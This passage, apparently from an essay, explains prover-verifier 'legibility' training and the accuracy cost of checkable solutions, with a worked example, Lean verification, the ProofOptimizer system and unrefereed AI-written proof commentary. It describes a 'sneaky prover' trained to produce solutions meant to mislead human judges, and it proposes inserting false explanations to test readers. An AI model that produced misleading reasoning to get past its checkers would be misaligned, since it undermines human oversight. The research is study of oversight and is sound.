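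People then judged the solutions under a time limit. Without one, almost anyone could have checked solutions to school-level problems, so the limit was a way to imitate mathematics that is too hard for the person checking it. As training progressed, the judges became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's.

Training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy the most, but made its solutions harder to judge, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them. The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy. The researchers called this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

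Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how users find out what is right. Suppose that one model solves 80% of problems and users can confirm 70% of its correct solutions, while a more legible model solves 70% and users can confirm 85% of those. Out of 100 problems, users end up with

first model: 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 56 confirmed solutions

more legible model: 100 × 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 60 confirmed solutions

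The less accurate model is slightly more useful. But if a program such as Lean can confirm every correct solution, users get 80 from the more accurate model and 70 from the less accurate one, so there is no longer a reason to give up accuracy to make checking easier. People still need legible proofs to understand them, but a correct proof can be made legible in a separate step.

Later work on formal proofs uses this approach. Aryal describes ProofOptimizer, a model trained to simplify Lean proofs found by other systems. It more than halves their length on competition problems. Because the kernel can check every rewritten proof and the original remains available, a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The shortened Riemann proof is a much larger example of the same approach.

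However, neither a shorter Lean proof nor a certified theorem guarantees a good explanation in ordinary language. AI agents have written a section-by-section commentary on the shortened Riemann proof, and no person had refereed it when Fukui described it. The kernel does not check the commentary, so it cannot catch a false reason given for a true step. Readers may also miss the error, since they already know that the theorem is true. To test such commentaries, researchers could borrow an idea from the sneaky prover and insert false explanations into some passages, then see whether mathematicians who have studied the text can find them.
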